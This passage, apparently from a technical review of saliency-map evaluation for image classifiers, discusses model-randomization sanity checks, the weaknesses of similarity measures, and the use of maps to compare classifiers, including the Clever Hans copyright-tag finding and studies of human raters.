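Here Mₜ is the network trained on task t and M′ is the random network. Adebayo and colleagues' test measures the difference in brackets for one ordinary task, such as naming digits.

Confounding is a slightly misleading name for the problem, because the original test compares two maps of the same image, which holds X fixed and already blocks the back-door path. The formula instead adds a sum over tasks. If a method ignores the network, the difference is zero for every task, so a clear difference on one task is enough to show that the method doesn't ignore it.

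Yona and Greenfeld designed three tasks where a trained network should respond to different parts of the image from a random one:

- They deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones, which it did perfectly.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99 per cent accuracy.
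- They joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, in random positions. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label was always the class of the photograph from the espresso group. A pretrained ResNet-18 learned this with an accuracy of about 77 per cent.

Guided backpropagation passed on all three. Once the network had learned the task, the method's map for a photograph of an espresso next to one of a baboon gave positive scores only to the espresso. With random weights, or with the pretrained weights before this extra training, the map highlighted both photographs. The gradient behaved the same way, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in the test to prefer either method.

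Their evidence is a set of example maps, which readers have to judge by eye. The maps are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights. But Nie and colleagues had already found that its maps depend on the early layers and hardly on the class, and the new results fit that account. A network that detects rectangles presumably learns different early filters from one that recognizes digits, and the extra training on photograph pairs could have changed the early layers too. Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks, but randomizing only the top layer of the espresso network would have been more informative, because it would show whether the map depends on the layer that produces the answer.

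One reply to the MNIST argument is that failing the test on a given task is a real drawback for debugging on that task, even when the method isn't at fault. Suppose a trained and a random network both respond to the strokes of a 3. A map of the strokes is correct for both, but an engineer can't use it to tell the working network from the broken one.

### Text and object detectors

The result also depends on the type of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the parameter test on BERT, a language model, which they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They used integrated gradients in its usual form and also without the multiplier, the distance between the input and the baseline. On a photograph, dropping the multiplier cut the SSIM after randomization almost by half.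 On text, both versions changed. The median cosine similarity between the original and new explanations was close to 0. (Cosine similarity treats each map as a vector and depends only on the angle between the two.)

The difference comes from how text enters the network. BERT turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long vector, and integrated gradients scores every number in it. People can't interpret scores for single numbers, so Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up the scores for each token, and positive and negative ones cancelled. Pixels keep their separate scores, so the pattern that the multiplier copies from the image remains in the map.

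Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because they measured similarity with SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The median rank correlation was close to 0 for both. They also used only one input for the main results and ten for the averages.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, to three object detectors, networks that find objects in a photograph and draw a box around each. For 15 detections, they scored the change in the saliency map after full randomization on six visual criteria, such as whether the map still looked like the output of an edge detector. A higher score means the map is more sensitive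 to randomization.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation (both versions) | Integrated gradients (both versions) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The detector mattered more than the method, partly because the same method can compute something different in another network. Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals at ReLU units. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so the method acts like the ordinary gradient there, and its score of 7 is effectively the gradient's score.

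The scoring is subjective, and some criteria are easy to meet. For example, a map earns a point if the range of its values changes, even if the pattern stays the same. Padmanabhan and colleagues also contradict themselves about which methods passed. They write in their results that all the methods pass the parameter test, but in their conclusion that only the maps for EfficientDet-D0 pass both the parameter and the label test. Without an agreed threshold for "similar", it is hard to say which account is right.

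### What a half-random network still responds to

Cascading randomization starts at the top, so for most of the test the lower layers keep their learned weights. Binder and colleagues write such a network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the intact lower layers and g for the randomized upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, f can't respond to it either, whatever the weights in g. A faithful method must then give the pixel a score near 0 both before and after randomization.

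For example, the lower layers of a tiny network might compute two features from four pixels, a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₃). Let the image be (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 1). The trained class score is 2a + b, and random weights turn it into −a + 3b. Gradient × input gives the exact contributions for both:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 2a + b | 1.8 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
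| Randomized, −a + 3b | −0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Pixel 4 is the brightest but scores 0 in both maps, because neither feature uses it. The maps' absolute values have a rank correlation of 0.8, even though both maps are correct and the upper layer has no learned weights left. When the signs are kept, the correlation is −0.4.

Binder and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they randomized VGG-16 from layer 12 upwards and computed maps with a version of LRP. They repeated this with five different sets of random weights. Both before and after randomization, the maps highlighted the outline of a fish and the ball, hole and flagstick on a golf course, and marked the surface of a lake, a patch of skin and some grass as irrelevant. A map of the activations at layer 12, which doesn't involve the upper layers, showed much of the same structure.

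Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose that a unit in the first randomized layer has m large inputs and n small ones, and every large input is at least K times any small one. The unit's new weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0. If the large inputs make a positive contribution in total, the probability that the small inputs match or exceed it is at most

½ − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(m/n))

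For K = 10, this is about 3 per cent with equal numbers of large and small inputs, and about 9 per cent with nine small inputs for every large one. The parts of an image that excite the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the output of the randomized network as well, and a good map should show this. The proof covers only a single unit, so for whole networks Binder and colleagues rely on the maps they observed.

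In some networks, even the class scores can stay similar after a layer is randomized. ResNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layer's weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late convolutional layer of a ResNet-34, its 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should therefore have stayed much the same, and their LRP maps did. The part of the map that came through the skip connection hardly changed, although the weaker part that came through the random weights changed a great deal.

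The argument about skip connections applies to tests that randomize a single layer, but cascading randomization begins with the layer that produces the class scores, and ResNets have no skip connection around that layer. No learned features remain at the end of the cascade, so learned features can't explain why guided backpropagation still reproduces the image. Sixt and colleagues' evidence against the z⁺-rule didn't depend on random weights alone. Someone could accept all of Binder and colleagues' points and still reject both guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule.

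Binder and colleagues suggest comparing maps only at pixels that the lower layers respond to, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. They concede that these corrections are hard to define formally or have to be tailored to an architecture, in which case the test is no longer universal. They also think randomizing from the bottom up could be more informative, because it removes the strongly activated features.

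### Noise gets a nearly perfect score

A map can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with what the network learned. Take two maps whose patches have a covariance of zero or more. For given means and variances, SSIM is closest to zero when the covariance is exactly zero. Binder and colleagues show that this minimum is at most

C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches. The derivation is short. SSIM is a product of two fractions, and the one that compares the means can't exceed 1. The other has 2σ_AB + C₂ on top, which shrinks to C₂ when the covariance σ_AB is zero.

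A common choice for C₂ is 0.0009 for maps scaled from 0 to 1. If both patches have a variance of 0.04, the bound is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.011. Lower similarity is better in this test, so two maps of pure noise score almost perfectly.

A useless method can benefit from this. For example, we could add fresh noise to every map from an edge detector until the noise makes up nine tenths of the variance. Two such maps of the same image would have a covariance of 0.004. With equal means, their SSIM would be 0.0089/0.0809, or about 0.11, although only the noise changed.

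Other measures have the same weakness. Two unrelated noise maps have an expected rank correlation of 0. Binder and colleagues also tried the mean squared difference between maps, after scaling each map so that its mean square was 1. This difference is about 2 for two unrelated maps with means near zero, and the gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2 in their experiments. They suspect that these methods do well partly because their maps are noisy, and cite Balduzzi and colleagues, who found that gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise.

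Running the method twice on the same network and image would still distinguish the gradient from a random number generator, because the gradient gives the same map each time. But if the map's fine detail changes easily, a large drop in similarity doesn't show that the map reflects anything important about the network.

### Different measures, different verdicts

In Kokhlikyan and colleagues' test on photographs, the multiplier changed SSIM greatly, but rank correlation was near 0 with or without it. When Padmanabhan and colleagues randomized the object detectors' weights, Faster R-CNN's maps developed a checkerboard pattern. The pattern shifted across the image, but SSIM stayed high because the grids resembled each other.

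Cosine similarity can be misleading when all the scores are positive. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) introduces a medical-image classifier that gives each of 196 patches a positive score, and the scores add up to 1. Angelakis compared 3,600 of its maps before and after converting most of the network's calculations to 8-bit integers. The mean cosine similarity was 0.999955, the mean rank correlation was 0.9944, and the highest-scoring tenth of the patches overlapped by 96.92 per cent. All three measures correctly indicate that the maps hardly changed.

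But cosine similarity would also be high for unrelated maps of this kind. Suppose that both maps have the same mean and that their standard deviation is 20 per cent of it. Their expected cosine similarity is about

1 / (1 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.96

even though the highest-scoring tenths overlap only by chance, at about 10 per cent. Someone who used cosine similarity alone would conclude that the map had survived randomization when its pattern had changed completely.

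*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind the maps as well as the maps themselves. It treats a method's backward pass as a set of paths from the class score to the pixels, each with a probability. If P and Q are the path probabilities for the trained and randomized networks, the Hellinger distance between them is

H = √(1 − Σ √(P(ζ) · Q(ζ)))

where the sum runs over all paths ζ. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks have no path in common.

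Two networks can produce the same map even if they share no path. Suppose a network has two pixels and two hidden units. When trained, it sends half of the relevance to pixel 1 through the left unit and half to pixel 2 through the right unit. When randomized, it sends half to pixel 1 through the right unit and half to pixel 2 through the left unit. The map is (½, ½) both times, but H is 1.

Something similar happened in real networks. The Hellinger distance rose when the first layer was randomized and levelled off near its value for fully random networks, but the maps kept more of their structure. After full randomization, one version of LRP still had an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and another version had 0.341 on VGG-16. So a method's calculation can depend heavily on the learned weights while its map shows little of that dependence.

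*Playing the Network Backward* nonetheless counts these maps as failures, which seems right, because a person debugging a network sees the map, not the paths. A large Hellinger distance may also be too easy to achieve. Two well-trained networks that started from different random weights would probably be far apart too, since their hidden units don't correspond to each other.

### Whether to keep the signs

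For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the sign separates pixels that raised the class score from pixels that lowered it. Sundararajan and Taly objected in a 2018 note that Adebayo and colleagues had discarded the signs. According to Binder and colleagues, the note shows that integrated gradients passes the cascading test when the maps keep their signs. Taking absolute values hides the change in the four-pixel example, where pixel 1 was the strongest evidence for the class under the trained weights and the strongest evidence against it under the random ones.

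Whether this means integrated gradients passes depends on how people view the maps. The unsigned test suits heatmaps that show absolute values, as many do. Analysts who show positive and negative scores in different colours should keep the signs in the test too. They should also check, as Sixt and colleagues did, whether randomization has merely reversed the sign of the whole map.

How the maps are scaled also affects the comparison. Adebayo and colleagues divide each map by its largest absolute value, which can depend on one extreme pixel. Binder and colleagues point out that this adds random variation to the comparison, and instead divide each map by the square root of its mean square.

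### A method built to pass

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) modifies gradient × input with these tests in mind. The method computes a map for every class and compares the classes' scores at each pixel. In the chosen class's map, a pixel keeps a positive score only if no other class has a higher one there, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. All other pixels are set to 0. For example, a pixel that scores 0.4 for "3" and 0.6 for "8" is set to 0 in the map for "3".

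With random weights, every class is equally likely to have the highest or lowest score at a pixel, so most pixels in the chosen class's map become 0. Gupta and Arora put the probability that a pixel becomes 0 at 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of classes, but 1 − 2/k is closer because a pixel is kept if the chosen class has either the highest or the lowest score. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the map is almost blank under either formula.

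A trained network should keep more of its map because the pixel scores for each class approximately add up to that class's score. The chosen class often scores two to four times as high as the others, so it wins more pixels. Gupta and Arora support this with simulations and a simplified model, not a general proof.

Competitive gradient × input passed the randomization tests, as intended, though Gupta and Arora judged all the results by eye. On VGG-19, randomizing any layer made the competitive map almost blank, while ordinary gradient × input still showed a bird. On a network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels, the digit 3 was visible in the ordinary map but not in the competitive one. Adding competition to LRP also removed much of the bird's shape.

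This shows that a simple change can fix a method's result on the test, but not that the new map is more faithful. For example, let the score for "3" be 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the score for "8" be 3x₁, and let both pixels be 1. The scores are 4 and 3, so the classifier predicts "3". Gradient × input gives (2, 2) for "3", but pixel 1 contributes more to the score for "8", so the competition removes it. The resulting map, (0, 2), leaves out half of the score for "3".

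The competitive map makes more sense as an explanation of why "3" scored higher than "8". The difference between the two scores is −x₁ + 2x₂, so pixel 1 did count against "3". Gupta and Arora changed the question the map answers as well as its test result, and that result doesn't show which question a user needs answered.

### Rejecting a method and ranking methods

Binder and colleagues began by showing that two kinds of test rank saliency methods differently. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients in a cascading randomization test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They then replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the classifier's output fell. On this occlusion test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the other three methods.

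Zimmermann and Loho (2026) found similar results in *Hidden Monotonicity*. They removed pixels from 566 images in order of their saliency scores and measured the drop in VGG-16's class score. Over the first 20 per cent of pixels, guided backpropagation scored 2.302, integrated gradients 1.851 and a random order 1.585, where higher is better. They chose the best layer for guided backpropagation but not for integrated gradients, which may account for some of the gap.

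However, good occlusion results don't prove that guided backpropagation explains the class. If a photograph shows only a ship, a map that highlights the ship regardless of the class will still lead the researcher to blur the ship, which lowers the score for "ship". Binder and colleagues also acknowledge that occlusion produces partly implausible images and that its results depend on how one alters the images. Their argument against using randomization to rank methods doesn't depend on the occlusion results, since the effect of noise on SSIM is enough to support it.

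A randomization test can show that a saliency method is unsuitable for finding faults in the randomized layers. To conclude this from a map that stays the same, the researcher must check that the classifier's output changed, compare the maps as people will see them, and rule out that both networks simply respond to the same pixels. The case against the z⁺-rule is strong, because its maps also stay almost the same when a different class is explained on a trained network. The case against signed integrated gradients is weak, and a moderate similarity on MNIST proves little about any method.

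The test can't be used to rank methods. One method might have an SSIM of 0.2 and another 0.4 because the first method's maps depend more on what the network learned, or only because they contain more noise. Binder and colleagues would therefore use the score only to decide whether randomization affects a map at all, not to choose between methods that pass. Angelakis is similarly cautious in evaluating the medical-image classifier, treating 168 parameter-randomization checks as one kind of evidence alongside tests of faithfulness and stability.

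## Using saliency maps to compare classifiers

Randomization tests compare a trained network with a damaged copy of itself. More often, people have two working classifiers and want to know which one relies on better evidence. They apply the same saliency method to both and compare the maps they produce for the same image.

If the two maps of an STL-10 ship differ, one classifier may recognise ships by the hull and the other by the water, which is the kind of difference a researcher hopes to find. Alternatively, both may rely on the hull, and the maps may differ only because the networks' architectures affect the saliency method. The difference may also be due to chance in training. A network starts from random weights and sees its training images in random order, so a second run with a new random seed (the number that sets these choices) ends with different weights and may give a different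 map.

### One function, two maps

A network's construction can affect the map even when it has no effect on the output. For example, one network might compute its class score directly as x₁ + x₂. Another might have two hidden units and subtract one from the other:

ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁)

If pixel values are never negative, the second network also computes x₁ + x₂. For the image (1, 1), both networks return 2 and have gradient (1, 1). The z⁺-rule, which counts only positive contributions, gives the map (1, 1) for the first network. In the second, it ignores the subtracted unit, assigns the whole score to the other unit and divides it between the pixels in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives (1.33, 0.67). A researcher who compared these maps would wrongly conclude that the second network relies more on pixel 1.

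This problem is more visible with Grad-CAM. For a 224 × 224 image, its grid has 14 × 14 cells in VGG-16 but only 7 × 7 in ResNet-50, so the ResNet map looks vaguer even if both networks rely on the same part of the ship.

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) compared three architectures with a method that largely avoids the problem. The method searches for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the class score high when a generative model fills in the rest of the image. Two networks with identical outputs would therefore get the same map, apart from randomness in the search. For a photograph of a bird that all three networks classified correctly, AlexNet's map concentrated on the body, while the VGG and ResNet maps concentrated on the head. Chang and colleagues judged this by eye, from a few images and one network per architecture,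 so the difference could still be due to the training seed.

### Controls

Retraining each architecture with several seeds shows how far the maps differ by chance. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Classifiers compared | Mean rank correlation of their maps |
|---|---|
| Architecture A and architecture B | 0.50 |
| Architecture A, two different seeds | 0.55 |

The correlation of 0.50 between A's and B's maps is weak evidence that the two classifiers use different pixels, because retraining A with a new seed changed its maps almost as much as switching to B did. If the maps from A's two seeds had correlated at 0.95, the same 0.50 would be much stronger evidence.

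More test images won't solve this. Ten thousand images would give a precise average for these particular networks, but in a comparison of architectures the sample size is the number of training runs. With three runs of each architecture, there are only ten ways to split the six networks into two groups of three. Even if the split by architecture separates the maps better than all the others, this would happen by chance one time in ten. Four runs of each give 35 splits, so the smallest possible p-value falls to about 0.03.

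The classifiers should also have similar accuracy and make the same predictions on the images compared. If one network classifies the photograph as a ship and the other as a truck, and each map explains the predicted class, one map will explain "ship" and the other "truck". Even maps for the same class can differ because one network has failed to recognise the object. However, requiring the same predictions excludes images on which the classifiers disagree, and those images may best reveal how the classifiers differ.

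The comparison also needs a pair of classifiers with a known difference. A researcher could train one copy of A on ships at sea and another on ships pasted onto random backgrounds, then confirm that only the first fails when the water is removed. If the two copies' maps correlate at 0.52, the method does not reveal a large difference, and its result for A and B is weak evidence. If they correlate at 0.10, the method can detect when classifiers rely on different evidence. Even then, the correlation of 0.50 between A's and B's maps is only slightly lower than retraining alone produces.

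### The copyright tag on the horses

The best-known comparison of this kind found a flaw that accuracy had hidden. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared a deep network with a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that describes many small patches of an image, averages the descriptions into one long vector and applies a linear classifier. They used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object with a box drawn around each object. Average precision, in per cent, measures how well a classifier ranks photographs that contain the object above those that don't:

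| Class | Fisher vector | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 55.99 | 72.12 |

They computed the maps with LRP, which they extended to Fisher vectors. For sheep, the deep network relied on the animal's outline, while the Fisher-vector classifier relied on the texture of the wool and on the grass. For boats, the deep network's maps highlighted the boat, while the Fisher-vector classifier's maps highlighted the water below it. Maps averaged over all landscape-format boat photographs showed the same difference.

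The Fisher-vector classifier and the deep network recognized horses almost equally well. But in the horse photograph that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined, nearly all of the Fisher-vector classifier's relevance was on a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner, while the deep network's map highlighted the horse.

To measure how much a classifier relies on surroundings, they divided the average relevance of the pixels outside the object's box by the average inside it:

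μ = [(1/|P_out|) · Σ R_q] / [(1/|P_in|) · Σ R_p]

where R is a pixel's relevance, and q and p run over the pixels outside and inside the box. The ratio corrects for area. If the box covers a quarter of the image and half of the relevance falls outside it, μ is 1/3, not 1. Boxes are a crude guide, though, because the box around an aeroplane at take-off contains a lot of sky.

This comparison lacks several of the controls. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained the Fisher-vector classifier on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, but they trained the deep network on ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on the 2012 edition. If fewer of the 2012 horse images had the tag, it was a weaker cue for the deep network to learn. We therefore can't conclude that Fisher vectors are more prone to such shortcuts.

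The method also treats the two classifiers differently. For Fisher vectors, LRP spreads each patch's relevance evenly over all its pixels. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) acknowledges that this lowers the resolution and makes the Fisher-vector maps look coarser. A patch that straddles the edge of a boat gives relevance to both the boat and the water, even if the classifier only used the boat.

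The finding about the tag still holds, because editing the images confirmed that the Fisher-vector classifier depended on the tag, as the map had suggested. According to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, about a fifth of the horse photographs carried the tag. Without it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the classifier called the car a horse.

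### Asking people to pick the better classifier

*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, tested whether people could use explanations to choose between classifiers. Its main trial used two text classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One was trained on the original posts, which contain giveaways such as the names of frequent posters, and the other on a cleaned version. The first was more accurate on test posts from the same collection (94.0 per cent against 88.6) but less accurate on a new set of web pages (57.3 per cent against 69.0). Crowd workers saw which words each classifier had relied on in a few example posts. When LIME produced the explanations and a procedure selected informative examples, 89 per cent of workers picked the classifier that did better on the web pages.

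This trial had a right answer that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanations, and people who chose by accuracy on the original collection would have picked the wrong classifier. However, the task suited people's background knowledge, since anyone can see that a poster's name is poor evidence of a post's subject. It may be much harder to judge whether a patch of a medical scan is good evidence.

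Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a trial with images, in which 27 graduate students judged a single classifier, the one that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Its training photographs had snow in every picture of a wolf and in none of a husky. After the students saw ten predictions, including two mistakes, ten students trusted the classifier. After they saw the explanations, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so some of the change may have come from a second look at the photographs.

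To evaluate Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 crowd workers to compare maps from two image classifiers, AlexNet and the stronger VGG-16, which had mean average precisions of 69.20 and 79.09 per cent on PASCAL VOC. They used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers could not judge the networks by their predictions. For each image, workers compared the two networks' maps and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The mean rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

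The workers were right about VGG-16, but they may have preferred it just because its maps were sharper. Guided backpropagation largely redraws the image, and Nie and colleagues' theory predicts a better copy when a network has small patches. AlexNet's first layer uses patches of 11 × 11 pixels, or 363 values in colour, while VGG-16's uses patches of 3 × 3, or 27 values. By the theory's formula, AlexNet would need about 13 times as many filters as VGG-16 to copy the image equally well, but it has 96 to VGG-16's 64. The formula assumes random weights, so it is only a rough guide to trained networks. A fairer trial would compare a well-trained and a poorly trained network of the same architecture.

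### Networks with planted bugs

Comparisons of this kind need pairs of classifiers with a known difference. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) created such pairs in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* by planting bugs in image classifiers. They checked first whether the bugs showed up in the saliency maps, and then whether people noticed them.

One experiment used a training set in which every bird was pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network labelled 97 per cent of empty backgrounds with the matching animal, so it had clearly learned to use the background. The experiment then used SSIM to compare the network's saliency maps with two reference maps. One gave equal importance to all of the background and none to the animal. The other weighted the background by the network's saliency map for the background alone.

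All the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the weighted reference. Against the uniform reference, most scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-squared, which squares the SmoothGrad values, scored 0.063, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy maps instead of their average, scored 0.075. VarGrad also had the highest score against the weighted reference, 0.98. The weighted reference is built from a map by the same method being scored, so the method is partly compared with itself, and the high scores are weaker evidence than they look. Adebayo and colleagues still concluded that the methods could reveal the background bug.

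The methods did much worse at revealing wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the training labels and compared each mislabelled image's map with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The two maps were similar for every method, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. But the faulty network reached only 93.2 per cent accuracy on its training set, so it may never have learned many of the wrong labels. For those images, the two networks might have used nearly the same evidence, and faithful maps would then look alike.

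They also compared maps of the same Fashion-MNIST images from a network trained on Fashion-MNIST and from networks trained on other data. These are the means for 190 images:

| Method | MNIST network, SSIM | MNIST network, rank correlation | ImageNet VGG-16, SSIM | ImageNet VGG-16, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
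| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The maps for a shirt are similar, both by eye and by SSIM, whether the network learned to recognise clothes or digits. But the table shows a rank correlation near zero between the gradient maps. This is evidence that the change of task affected the maps only if two Fashion-MNIST networks with different seeds have gradient maps with a higher rank correlation, and theirs might also be near zero.

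For the human study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and the saliency maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
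| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels mainly because its predictions were wrong. They gave the same reason for rejecting a network with a randomized top layer and one tested on breeds outside its training set. The maps were an important factor only for the classifier with the background bug. Most participants reported that its maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. With integrated gradients, its median recommendation was the same as the normal classifier's.

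These results are consistent with the Grad-CAM trial, where the predictions were identical and people had only the maps to judge by. When people can see the predictions, they mostly use those. Adebayo and colleagues point out that using dog breeds may encourage this, because people can check the answers themselves, and that it might not hold for tasks outside the participants' expertise.

### A ship recognised by the water

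Some researchers go further and claim that one classifier is more interpretable than another because its maps fit the objects better. The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU. If H is the set of highlighted pixels and O the set of pixels that belong to the object,

IoU = |H ∩ O| / |H ∪ O|

which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 if they don't overlap.

Suppose that one classifier recognises the ship in an STL-10 photograph by its hull and another by the water. A faithful saliency method highlights the hull for the first classifier and the water for the second. A method that highlights the hull whichever classifier it is applied to is unfaithful.

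| Classifier | IoU, faithful method | IoU, unfaithful method |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the hull | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Relies on the water | 0 | 0.75 |

The faithful maps explain both classifiers equally well. The map of the water may even be more useful, because it shows that the classifier could fail on a ship in dry dock. Yet judging by IoU, we would call this classifier uninterpretable. If we used the unfaithful method, the IoU would not reveal that the classifier relies on water.

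A low IoU doesn't always mean the classifier is bad, either. If a third classifier recognised the ship by its funnel, which covers 200 pixels, a map that marked exactly those pixels would score only 0.10.

There are good reasons to prefer the classifier that relies on the hull, but they concern how it will do on new images, which we can test directly with photographs of ships on land. The overlap score adds information about the classifier only if we already trust the saliency method. Chang and colleagues made a similar assumption when they compared ways of filling in missing pixels on 1,971 ImageNet photographs. They counted highlighted pixels outside the object's box as artefacts, so a map that correctly showed a classifier relying on the water would have counted against the method that produced it.

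### Training for consistent maps

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Network Interpretability via Explanation Consistency Evaluation*, train classifiers to have steadier maps. During training they repeat the following steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for each training image.
2. Add noise designed to mislead the classifier, mostly where the heatmap is low.
3. Compute the heatmap again and measure how far it has changed.
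4. Give the image more weight in the next round of training if its heatmap or predicted class changed.

The idea is that noise in the background shouldn't matter to a classifier that relies on the object.

STL-10 doesn't include object outlines, so Wu and colleagues couldn't compute the IoU on it. For each of 100 test images, they showed crowd workers two maps, one from an ordinary network and one from a network trained by their method, and asked which was more informative. At least five workers judged each pair, and the majority decided.

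| Network and saliency method | New map better | No real difference | New map worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 37% | 53% | 10% |
| VGG-16, integrated gradients | 34% | 52% | 14% |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 43% | 49% | 8% |
| ResNet-50, integrated gradients | 45% | 45% | 10% |

The raters clearly preferred the new maps when they saw a difference. But they had first seen examples of better and worse heatmaps, and nobody knew what the classifier relied on, so the result only shows which maps the raters found more plausible.

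On PASCAL VOC, which does have outlines, Wu and colleagues report the mean IoU as "interpretability". For Grad-CAM maps of ResNet-50, it rose from 0.0938 to 0.1285 with one version of their training. For MobileNetV2, it rose only from 0.1967 to 0.1990, although the network's accuracy improved more, from 53.31 to 55.80 per cent. An ordinary MobileNetV2 scores about twice as high as an ordinary ResNet-50, but that gap could easily reflect how Grad-CAM works on each architecture rather than a difference in interpretability. The figures are averages of three trials, but a gain as small as 0.0023 means little without the spread between trials.

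Their best evidence comes from accuracy rather than maps. On ImageNet-9, a set of photographs with altered backgrounds, the same training raised accuracy from 70.7 to 82.1 per cent, which suggests that the classifier had come to rely less on the background. But giving more weight to images that were hard for the network to classify raised accuracy to 78.8 per cent without any maps, so most of the gain didn't require explanations.

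Apicella and colleagues also use explanations in training. In their network, one branch extracts features from the image, while a second learns to imitate SHAP maps and passes information to the final classifier. On STL-10, this raised accuracy from 52.59 to 55.86 per cent for LeNet-5 and from 91.07 to 95.79 per cent for MobileNet. Based on example maps, they suggest that the network has a human-like focus that makes its decisions more interpretable, but they say this needs further study.

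However, the map comes only from the second branch, while the predicted class depends on both. Randomizing the feature extractor's weights could change the prediction completely but would leave the map unchanged. A map from this network can therefore look human-like without showing everything the decision depends on.

### Classifiers built from prototypes

Another way to make a classifier interpretable is to have it compare each image with typical examples of each class, called prototypes. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) introduces KMEx, a method that converts an ordinary network into such a classifier. KMEx keeps the part of the network that turns an image into a vector. For each class, it groups the training images' vectors into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a prototype. A new image receives the class of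 the nearest prototype.

With five prototypes per class, the conversion barely affected accuracy. On MNIST, the original ResNet-34 and the converted version both scored 99.4 per cent. On STL-10, the original scored 91.8 per cent and the converted version 91.9. Three competing designs that require special training scored between 85.6 and 88.1 per cent on STL-10.

Gautam and colleagues also found that some prototype classifiers are less transparent than they look, because some of their prototypes are never the most similar one for any training image. Showing users these unused prototypes gives a false idea of how the classifier works. In ProtoPNet, 61 per cent of prototypes were unused on MNIST and 22 per cent on STL-10. In ProtoVAE, none were unused on MNIST, but 64 per cent were on STL-10. KMEx had no unused prototypes on either dataset. This measure is based on what the classifier does,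 so it doesn't depend on whether the maps look right.

Their measure of the maps' faithfulness is more doubtful. They scale the LRP maps of the prototype classifier and of an ordinary ResNet-34 so that each adds up to 1, then compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

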